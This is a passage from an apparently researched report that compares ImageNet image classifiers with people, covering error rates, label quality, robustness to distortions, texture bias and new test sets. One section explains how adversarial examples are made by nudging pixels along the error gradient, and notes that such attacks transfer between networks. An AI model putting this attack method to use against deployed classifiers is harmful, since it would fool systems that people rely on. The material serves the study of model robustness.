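| February 2015 | Microsoft, the 4.94% system | 4.94% | 74 |
| February 2015 | Google, with batch normalization | 4.82% | 72 |
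| May 2015 | Baidu (withdrawn) | 4.58% | 69 |
| December 2015 | Microsoft, ResNet | 3.57% | 54 |

Google's result followed Microsoft's by a few days. Baidu withdrew its May result after the organisers found that its team had tried far more versions on the test set than the two a week the rules allowed. A team that does this can keep whichever version best fits the test photographs, so its score overstates the system's accuracy.

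Only ResNet's winning entry falls outside Karpathy's interval, and its lead of 22 photographs is too large to attribute to chance. December 2015 is therefore a better date than February for the first clear win over the 5.1% baseline. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) also dates the milestone to 2015, but relies on the 4.49% error of a single ResNet on the validation photographs. The contest entry is stronger evidence because 4.49% is still inside the interval.

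Kaiming He and colleagues, who built the 4.94% system, put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in their paper's subtitle, but they explained that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and a sample of 1,500 photographs. They also wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general. Machines still made obvious mistakes in cases that people find trivial when classifying everyday categories, such as those in an older contest called Pascal VOC.

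Their results by category support this caution. The system made no mistakes in 113 of the 1,000 categories, and it could name a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog). But it missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. Kaiming He and his colleagues attributed these failures to small objects, photographs with several objects, and categories whose members look very different from one another. Some of the spotlight photographs also required an understanding of the scene. When Microsoft announced the result, it credited the 5.1% to "humans" in "previous experiments", although the figure came from only one person.

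### Which people?

The interval accounts for the choice of photographs but not the choice of person, and people's error rates differ by far more than a percentage point or two. In February 2015, after several systems had passed his score, Karpathy added a note to his article: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. Karpathy's labmates, who had almost no training and less patience than he did, were at a different point on that curve.

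Karpathy guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. He based this on which of his own mistakes looked easy to fix. As a rough check, at least one of the two annotators was right on all but five of the 204 photographs they both labelled, which gives an error rate of 2.4%. GoogLeNet's was 4.9%. A real pair would do worse than 2.4%, because they would have to agree on their five guesses without knowing which of them was right. However, Russakovsky and colleagues judged that the official labels were wrong for two of the five photographs that both annotators missed.

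Five people at or around AI Impacts tried the task on Karpathy's interface without training. They labeled between 74% and 89% of the photographs correctly, with a median of 81%, or an error rate of 19%. They weren't a random sample, and each spent as long as they had patience for. AlexNet's winning entry in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, so by this standard machines passed people three years before the 2015 headlines. But if Karpathy is right in guessing that a careful group of experts would have an error rate of 3%, no system in 2015 outperformed such a group.

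### One guess, with every correct label accepted

The scoring method also affects whether people or programs do better. Allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial. The categories include five kinds of turtle, so a program that detects a turtle can guess all five. A person can do the same, but only by remembering that all five are on the list. Allowing only one guess is too strict when the photograph shows more than one thing, because only one label counts as correct.

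Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tried to fix both problems in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by allowing one guess and counting it as right if it named anything in the photograph that belonged to one of the categories. To find all the acceptable answers, three of them spent three months reviewing every first guess that 72 networks had made on about 40,000 photographs, nearly 183,000 different guesses in all. Of the photographs from the original validation set, 18.2% had more than one correct label. A typical network scored 8.9 percentage points higher on this measure than on top-1 accuracy, and 7.4 points lower than on top-5 accuracy.

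Five of the researchers then took the test. They trained on 3,000 other photographs, with extra practice on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the categories apart. For the hardest dogs, they consulted a judge with 20 years of experience at dog competitions. During the test, they could look at the guide and at 100 example photographs per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. They each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the researchers had collected for a 2019 study by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

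The table gives the share of correct answers. The columns for photographs without dogs and for objects only refer to the original set.

| | Original photographs | Without dogs | Objects only | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
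| Person E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Best network tested | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 89.6% |

All five people were much more accurate than ResNet-50, a network from the end of 2015. Shankar and colleagues put their accuracy 3 to 9 points above that of the best networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

Our own rough estimate is that the strongest network in the 4.94% system would have scored about 87% under the newer rules, based on its top-1 accuracy of 78.4% plus the typical gain of 8.9 points. Averaging it with five weaker networks would have raised this a little, but the lowest-scoring person got 91.9%. The system, which narrowly beat Karpathy under the contest's rules, would therefore probably have lost to all five of these people under the newer ones.

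By 2020, the best network was about as accurate as the better people on the original photographs. It had trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as ImageNet. Persons C and D were ahead of it by less than a percentage point. Person E was ahead by a margin that would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037), but this evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because E was the best of five people and the network was the best of 72.

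The columns for dogs and objects are consistent with Karpathy's experience. Removing the dogs raised the people's scores by 1.9 points on average and the best network's by half a point. On the 590 categories of objects, which don't require knowing a species or breed, four of the five people scored above 98%, and the best network scored 95%. All five people misidentified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misidentified the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

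The researchers mixed the new photographs with the original ones, and each person's scores on the two sets were within a point of each other. But the best network scored 5.9 points lower on the new photographs, and ResNet-50 scored 8.4 points lower. What the people had learned from their training was therefore not specific to the original test set.

The study has some weaknesses as a measure of ordinary human vision. All five participants were co-authors of the paper, and three had seen the test photographs while reviewing the labels, though they then stayed away from the data for six months. That break seems to have been enough, because the other two, D and E, had never seen the photographs and did about as well. Participants spent a median of 26 seconds per photograph, but up to 40 minutes on the hardest, and the whole set typically took 36 hours, or about a minute per photograph on average.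 Like Karpathy's score, these results reflect what people can do with preparation and patience, and are weak evidence of what they can do at a glance.

### How good were the labels?

Both ImageNet's original labels and the systems trained on them favor some correct answers over others. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers who voted on the labels didn't know what the other categories were. A worker asked whether a picture shows a passenger car may well say yes, even when another category, "school bus", fits better.

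In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs. They collected candidate labels from six networks and kept the original label where all six agreed with it. They showed each of the remaining photographs, about 25,000, to five human raters, with up to eight candidate labels side by side. After combining the answers, they had 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. They discarded the other 3,163 because no label survived for them.

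They then scored each network's single best guess against the new labels, and did the same for the original labels:

| | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Best single network of 2020 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

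The networks of 2012 to 2015 scored well below the original labels, which also reflect human performance, though people made them in a hurry. The best networks of 2020 scored slightly above them. When one of these 2020 networks disagreed with the original label and the raters accepted only one of the two, they usually accepted the network's.

Some of the later progress came from learning patterns in how the images were labelled. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor (87%) and a keyboard (78%), which are separate categories. A program that recognised everything in these pictures and chose one correct answer at random would match the official label 30% of the time. The best networks matched it 71% of the time, so they must have picked up cues about which object the label would name. VGG-16 already matched it 60% of the time in this category, but it did worse than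 the random-choice program would in three of the five categories for which Beyer and colleagues give details. The best network did better than that program would in all five.

This makes the problem less serious for the claims of 2015 than for those of 2020. Allowing five guesses also reduces the advantage, since a program or a person can list the computer, the monitor and the keyboard together. It doesn't remove the advantage, because a photograph can contain more than five of the categories, and Karpathy had only 13 examples to learn what the labellers tended to pick.

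Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. Karpathy checked 1,500 test photographs and found that 0.3% were mislabeled. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that Northcutt and colleagues put the figure at 5.8%, after Mechanical Turk workers checked validation labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. The two studies looked at different photographs and probably counted different things as wrong. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, Karpathy's error rate (5.1%) and the machine's (4.94%) are both lower than the share of wrong labels. This is possible because five guesses at a bird's species will often include the incorrect species on the label. But both would then have received some credit for matching errors, and the 0.16-point gap between them would mean even less.

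### The mistakes that remained by 2022

As networks improved, a growing share of their supposed mistakes turned out to be correct answers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 mistakes made by a network with 3 billion parameters on the 20,000 validation photographs relabelled by Shankar and colleagues. Five of the researchers reviewed the mistakes as a panel and discussed any new answer they disagreed on. They decided that 298 of the answers were correct, were unclear or had been marked against a faulty original label, which left 378 mistakes.

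The work could be laborious. In one case the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though it had no taxi sign. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and looked up the taxis there. They accepted the label because they found the same model of car among them.

They also found that 797 of the 50,000 validation photographs had exact copies in the training set, each with a different label from the one in the validation set. Many showed similar breeds of dog or several objects at once. Of the copies they could check against the newer labels, about two-thirds had training labels that were also correct.

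Vasudevan and colleagues then compared two networks with person E, using the 1,000 original photographs from the earlier human test and their own corrected labels:

| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 3 billion parameters | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups, a stronger network | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

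The stronger network made about 14 mistakes and E about 26. With only 1,000 photographs, chance could just about produce that difference. The comparison may also favour the networks a little, since the panel reviewed their mistakes in detail but not E's, which Shankar and colleagues had reviewed earlier. On objects, E was ahead by about one photograph. By 2022 the best networks had matched, and probably overtaken, a very well-prepared person on this test set, mostly by identifying animals more accurately.

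The panel still rated 41% of the first network's remaining mistakes, and 36% of the stronger one's, as "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories. In one, a network labelled a tray of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. From the major mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs that at least three of four leading networks had got badly wrong. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right. Among the newer networks that weren't used to choose the photographs, the best got 42 right.

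In a more recent audit, Peychev and colleagues used a program to sort the mistakes of 962 networks automatically. They grouped most of the categories into 161 families whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as the cornet and the French horn. Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a network's apparent top-1 mistakes. Confusion within a family accounted for up to 88% of the remaining mistakes among organisms and up to 50% among manufactured objects. The share of serious, unexplained failures fell as accuracy rose. At the same accuracy, it was lower in networks trained on more data.

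*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) added more labels to ImageNetV2 and tested 57 networks on it. The networks' top-1 accuracy was higher on photographs with only one correct label, probably because on photographs with several, they often gave a correct label other than the official one.

Neither audit tested any people. Vasudevan and colleagues reused person E's answers, so all these comparisons tested seven trained people in total: Karpathy, the second annotator who labelled 258 photographs, and the five authors who studied dog breeds for the 2020 test.

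## Where did the classifiers fail when people did not?

The networks failed most clearly on distorted pictures. When researchers showed people and networks the same noisy, blurred or rotated photographs, people did far better, even with only a fifth of a second to look. The networks also relied mostly on surface texture, whereas people relied on shape. On new photographs that people found no harder than the old ones, the networks lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. These are real differences from human vision, but the very low scores on two other tests, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, partly reflect how researchers chose the pictures and ran the tests. Adversarial examples are a mixed case because they can also sway people who see a picture only briefly.

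All of these results concern networks from 2012 to 2015. Later networks score much higher on most of the tests, but researchers still use the old ones as a reference point. For example, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 with people, using answers that people gave in a 2018 experiment.

### The same distorted pictures for people and networks

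A network trained on one collection of pictures may have to classify pictures of a different kind, which is called distribution shift. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) at the University of Tübingen gave people and networks the same task to find out how well both cope with it. The task used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, so nobody had to know breeds. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it to cut short further processing in the brain, and they had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short display makes the comparison fairer because these networks, unlike the brain, have no feedback between stages.

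In one experiment, the researchers added noise to grey, low-contrast versions of the photographs. Moderate noise shifted each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| | Correct without noise | Correct with moderate noise | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 46 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 48 |
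| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 51 |

As noise increased, VGG-16 went from being nine percentage points more accurate than people to 31 points less accurate. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be correct about 6% of the time. With even stronger noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. People also made more mistakes, but their answers stayed spread over all 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people perceive the noise as a layer in front of the object, whereas the networks may treat it as part of the object's texture.

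The gap was about as large for "eidolons", a computer-generated distortion meant to resemble how things look at the edge of vision. At a medium strength, the people got 75% right and the three networks averaged 38%. Other changes did much less harm. Removing the colour lowered the networks' accuracy by about five points and the people's by about two. VGG-16 also kept up with the people as contrast fell. At 1% contrast it got 17.5% right, while the people and the other two networks did no better than chance.

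The team then extended the study to twelve kinds of distortion and two deeper networks. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers from people and compared them with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The results fall into three groups:

- The networks did about as well as people when the pictures lost their colour or had their colours swapped for the opposite ones.
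- They did slightly worse with low contrast, with phase noise, which shifts the coarse and fine patterns in a picture relative to one another, and with power equalisation, which gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine patterns.
- They did much worse with random noise, with blur, with a filter that keeps only fine detail, with rotation, and with all three versions of the eidolon distortion.

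Most of these experiments had only five or six participants, and the colour one had only three. But each person answered over a thousand times, and a gap of 30 points is far too large to come from an unlucky choice of students. A bigger problem is that the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably been trained on the test pictures. This should have helped the networks, which makes their failures on the distorted versions more striking but weakens the evidence that they beat people on unaltered pictures.

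### Would practice have closed the gap?

The comparison may have been unfair, because people have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while the networks had trained almost entirely on clean photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by training versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. Each version trained on a single distortion was much more accurate than people on pictures with that distortion. ResNet-50 needs only about 76 times the retina figure at ten images per second, so that much computing was enough to beat people on any one of these distortions.

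But training on one distortion didn't prepare the networks for others. A ResNet-50 trained on "salt-and-pepper" noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, did little better than guessing on pictures with uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. The researchers also trained a network on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. It did well on all eight but got only 11 to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

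People had, in a sense, practised on some of these distortions in daily life, but hardly on eidolons, which a computer program generates, and they still recognised most of the objects. So the objection holds for any particular distortion, but not for the general ability to recognise objects despite unfamiliar ones. Training on every distortion isn't a practical way to acquire that ability, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

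### ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested networks on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, whereas the Tübingen experiments used 16. Their test set, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 kinds of damage applied, each at five strengths. The damage includes noise, blur, snow, fog, frost and heavy compression.

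Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so the paper scores each network relative to AlexNet. For each kind, it divides the network's errors over the five strengths by AlexNet's errors, and then averages the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scores 76.7% and VGG-19 88.9%. Because the paper also lists AlexNet's own error rates, it is possible to convert these scores back into ordinary top-1 errors. The last three columns are new calculations:

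| Network | Error on clean photographs | Error on damaged photographs | Increase (points) | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 79% | 35 | 37% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 70% | 43 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61% | 37 | 51% |

ResNet-50 did worse on damaged photographs than AlexNet did on clean ones, but when photographs were damaged it kept a clearly larger share of its correct answers than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich looked mainly at the increase in errors, which was about the same for both, and concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. That seems too harsh, because AlexNet got so many clean photographs wrong that it had fewer correct answers to lose.

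The paper also calls these "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman", but it didn't test any people. At the highest strength, some of the damage nearly destroys the picture, and people would also struggle to name a breed of dog. An error rate of 61% therefore doesn't show how far the classifiers fall short of human vision. The Tübingen results include a comparison with people for noise, blur and low contrast, but it is only a reasonable guess that people would do better with snow, frost and compression.

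Much smaller changes to the pictures also affected the answers. In a companion test called ImageNet-P, the pictures change a little from one frame to the next, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. ResNet-50 changed its first guess at about 5% of these one-pixel steps, or once or twice in a sequence of 30, and at about 11% of the steps when the object slowly changed size instead. Some of these changes were probably between similar categories, such as two breeds of terrier, but a person would be very unlikely to rename an object because the picture had moved by one pixel.

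Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried averaging ResNet-50's answers over ten crops of each picture, as the contest entries did. This made it more accurate overall but didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy it lost when pictures were damaged. The repeated passes that added so much computation to the systems of 2014 and 2015 probably did little for their robustness.

### Texture and shape

Noise and blur disturb an object's fine texture more than its outline. If the networks relied on texture, that would explain much of their trouble. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. They made the pictures with a program that repaints one image in the style of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top guess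 was "Indian elephant", with 64% confidence, and none of its first three guesses was a cat.

The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from objects and textures that all four of the networks they tested had identified correctly on their own. Ten people saw them briefly and picked one of the 16 categories. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were as follows:

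| | Went by shape | Went by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet, the least accurate of the four networks on ImageNet, was the closest to people here. Networks evidently didn't need to rely more on shape to do better on ImageNet.

An elephant-skinned cat has no correct label, so preferring texture there isn't a mistake. But the same paper includes tests with correct answers, and the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of objects. The gap was even larger on line drawings of the objects' edges. These pictures look very different from anything the networks had trained on, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity rather than missing texture.

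The strength of the preference also depends on how the pictures are made. The networks relied less on texture in a control experiment that used silhouettes cut out of textures, such as a bottle shape filled with fur. People's preference for shape was very stable, though. When the researchers asked another group to ignore the shape and name the texture, its members often still named the shape.

Networks learn to rely on texture because they can do well on ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a photograph and can't relate one patch to another. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture, a BagNet had the correct label among its five guesses for 80.3% of ImageNet's validation photographs. AlexNet, which can use the whole photograph, reached 81.8% with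 ten crops.

The researchers then repainted the entire ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures went by shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. It also came close to people's accuracy on most of the Tübingen distortions, although it had never trained on them. The exception was blur, where it did worse than the ordinary network.

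On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, training on the repainted pictures alone gave a score of 77.3%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7%, partly because this network was much less accurate on clean photographs. Training on the repainted and original pictures together gave 69.3%. Neither kind of training changes the architecture, so the network needs no more operations to run. A good part of the texture problem therefore came from the training pictures rather than a shortage of computing.

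### New photographs of the same kind

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the networks on new ordinary photographs. Defenders of the networks could say these are what matters, since distorted and repainted pictures are unusual. To build the new test set, ImageNetV2, the researchers took 10,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which the original collectors had also used. They chose pictures from about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions.

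| Network | Top-1 accuracy on the original photographs | Top-1 accuracy on the new photographs | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 (with batch normalization) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |

With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a difference of about one point, so the drop needs another cause. Overfitting to the original validation photographs does not seem to be the cause, although researchers had compared their designs on them for years. If it were, later networks should have lost the most accuracy, because they had more chance to benefit from those comparisons. Instead, the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

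Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had recorded how many workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, which is a rough measure of how clear an example it is. They then built two more test sets out of clearer examples:

| Test set | Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
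| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| Only photographs that at least 70% picked | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten most-picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets. Accuracy varied about as much among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. A network's ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how selective the collectors were about images, which is another reason not to give much weight to a lead of 0.16 points over one person.

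One reply to this finding concerns the matching. About ten workers rated each photograph, so the measured shares are noisy, and two sets with the same average could still differ in difficulty. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) corrected for the resulting bias and found that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Their result counts against the claim that networks do worse on equally hard photographs, but it doesn't show that the new photographs are harder for people.

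The other reply is that ImageNetV2 contains more photographs with several valid labels, where top-1 accuracy can count a correct answer as wrong. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, for which they tested 315 networks, most newer than ResNet. When only the official label counted, the networks' accuracy fell 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted, it fell 0 to 11 points, and less than one point for 78 of the networks. On a stricter measure, which gives a network as many guesses as a photograph has valid labels, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

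Labels explain part of the drop, but probably less than these figures suggest. Anzaku and colleagues count several valid labels for 48% of the new photographs and only 16% of the original ones, but the two counts come from different procedures. For the original photographs they used the labels of Beyer and colleagues, who didn't look for further labels on about half of the pictures. Shankar and colleagues applied one procedure to samples from both sets and found 30.0% and 34.4%. Accepting more labels for the new photographs makes them easier to classify correctly, which artificially shrinks the gap. Anzaku and colleagues also conclude that the networks do as well or better on the new photographs on average, which their own results don't support.

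Shankar and colleagues' test gives a better estimate of how much the labels matter, because it accepted every correct label on both sets. ResNet-50's accuracy still fell by 8.4 points. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts a drop of about 12 points for this network by the usual top-1 measure, so extra labels would account for roughly three or four points. This comparison is new to this report and rests on samples of 1,000 photographs. Whatever made the new pictures harder for the networks hardly affected the five people in Shankar and colleagues' test.

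### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

ImageNet's photographs tend to show objects in typical positions and places. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to remove these regularities. It shows movable household objects in more varied positions, sizes and settings, often half hidden or surrounded by other things. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet has 18,574 pictures in the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet, and that leading classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet.

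Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that this confuses recognising an object with finding the right object in a scene, which is the job of a different kind of program, an object detector. The photographs often show a cluttered room, and Barbu and colleagues ran the classifiers on the whole scene. A program that answers "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table has recognised an object, but not the labelled one.

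In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew a box around each labelled object and ran the classifiers on the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over Borji's own tests on whole scenes, but by only 10 to 15 points over the accuracy that Barbu and colleagues had reported, because the two teams ran different code. Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves about 25 to 35. Clutter therefore explains perhaps a third of the original drop, and the classifiers did much worse on these objects even after a person had marked where they were. The rest is most likely due to unusual angles and partly hidden objects, which people cope with every day. But without people's scores on the same cropped pictures and the same 113 categories, it's hard to measure the difference between the classifiers and human vision.

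ImageNet-A is even less suitable for measuring that difference. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how the dataset's developers downloaded many photographs of ImageNet categories and deleted every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. The 7,500 remaining photographs are unaltered, but the ResNet-50 networks used for the filtering score zero on them by construction. Karpathy's 2014 answers would also score zero on a set containing only the photographs he got wrong.

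Other networks, which played no part in selecting the ImageNet-A photographs, also got many of them wrong. This suggests that networks trained on ImageNet share weaknesses, perhaps because they rely on the same textures and backgrounds. It fits with Shankar and colleagues' finding of 27 photographs that all 72 of their networks got wrong. ImageNet-A can't show how often ResNet-50 fails on the photographs a person might take, and its developers didn't intend it to.

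### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel it, whereas the changes in the tests so far had nothing to do with how the network worked. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a network's answer almost at will with alterations too small for people to see.

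The method borrows a calculation from training. To adjust its weights, a training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and the rate at which the error would change if each weight rose slightly. An attacker leaves the weights alone and does the same calculation for the colour values in the photograph. In the simplest version, the attacker then changes every value by the same small amount:

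- if raising the value would increase the error, raise it
- if raising the value would reduce the error, lower it

The new picture is x + ε × sign(g), where x is the original picture, g is the gradient of the error with respect to x, and ε is the size of the change. To produce a particular wrong label, the attacker can instead follow the gradient of that label's score upwards.

How can such small changes have such a large effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that over short distances the networks behave almost linearly, so the effects of many tiny changes simply add up. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinearity and overfitting. A rough calculation, new here, shows how much the adding up matters. Suppose that a network is exactly linear and that all the colour values in a 224 × 224 photograph matter equally:

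- colour values: 150,528
- effect on a score when every change pushes in the same direction: 150,528 units
- typical effect when each change goes up or down at random: √150,528 ≈ 388 units

The adversarial change has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so it can cause errors while staying invisible. Random noise has to be plainly visible before it causes many errors, as in the Tübingen experiments.

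*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used a program called DeepFool to search for the smallest changes to 16,500 ImageNet photographs that would alter the answers of AlexNet and VGG-19. On average, the changes were about a thousandth of the size of the picture, with size measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of all the values. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a typical change is roughly a tenth of one step, which an ordinary image file can't store, so a practical attack would have to be somewhat larger. The smallest changes were around a hundred-millionth of the size of the picture for AlexNet and a ten-millionth for VGG-19, presumably because the network was already almost undecided between two labels.

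The attack also works when the classifier is allowed five guesses. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes a search for the smallest change to an image that pushes the correct label out of the top five, and applies it to AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet.

A comparison with people is difficult because an attacker needs the gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Human vision may have similar weak points that researchers have no way of searching for. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017, and it was one of their reasons for testing ordinary noise instead. Still, unequal access to gradients can't be the whole explanation. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network, which looked unchanged to people, often worked on another network with a different number of layers or different training pictures, even though the attacker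 had never used the second network's gradient.

However, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial changes also sway people who see the pictures only briefly, and later experiments support this. These results weaken the claim that adversarial examples show networks see in a completely different way from people, but a difference in degree remains. A network will mislabel a picture with an invisible change however many times it runs, whereas the effect on people appeared under brief viewing. If a longer look protects people, part of the protection may come from the further processing that the extra time allows, which a single pass through AlexNet or ResNet doesn't include.

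## How much computing do more robust image classifiers use?

Robustness, the ability to stay accurate on unfamiliar or damaged pictures, doesn't have to take extra computing per image. The early classifiers were brittle mostly because of the pictures they had trained on, and training on more varied pictures made even networks of ResNet-50's size more robust. By 2021, a network that needs about 1,200 times the retina figure, or 1% of the whole-brain figure, classified distorted pictures more accurately than people who saw them for a fifth of a second. ViT-22B, a 2023 Google network that relies on shape over texture almost as much as people do, needs about three times the whole-brain figure. But a specially trained ResNet-50 had already come close to ViT-22B's reliance on shape with a four-thousandth of the computing.

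If the networks of 2015 had failed because they used too little computation per image, their operation counts would understate what vision needs, and the comparison with Moravec's estimate would require a higher number. If they failed because of their training, the counts can still be used, since his estimate covers only running a finished program.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A network that does better on ImageNet usually does better on unfamiliar photographs too, so a higher score on a hard test set may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. Taking this into account, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. For 78 ordinary networks, they plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on a second test set and fitted a line. The line gives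 β(x), the accuracy to expect on the second set from a network that scores x on ImageNet. The "effective robustness" of a network f is the distance above the line:

- ρ(f) = accuracy on the second set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The ordinary networks stayed close to the line. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, the newer set of ordinary photographs (r² = 1.00), and nearly as good on ObjectNet, with its oddly placed household objects (r² = 0.95). These networks ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet and differed greatly in how many operations they used. Extra computing raised their accuracy on both sets but didn't move them above the line.

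Another 86 networks used methods meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted or adversarial pictures. Most of these methods did little to improve robustness on natural photographs. A network's effective robustness to artificial damage was only weakly correlated with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and for adversarial attacks the correlation was about zero.

The main exceptions were among 30 networks trained on more pictures than ImageNet provides. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 percentage points above the line on Taori and colleagues' tests of new photographs, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. These gains were small for so much data, and they were inconsistent, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below the line.

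The quantity of training data alone doesn't explain the gains in robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on only 125 of its categories, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change. They suspected that the variety or labelling of the pictures might matter, and expected real progress to require new algorithms.

### The same network with different training

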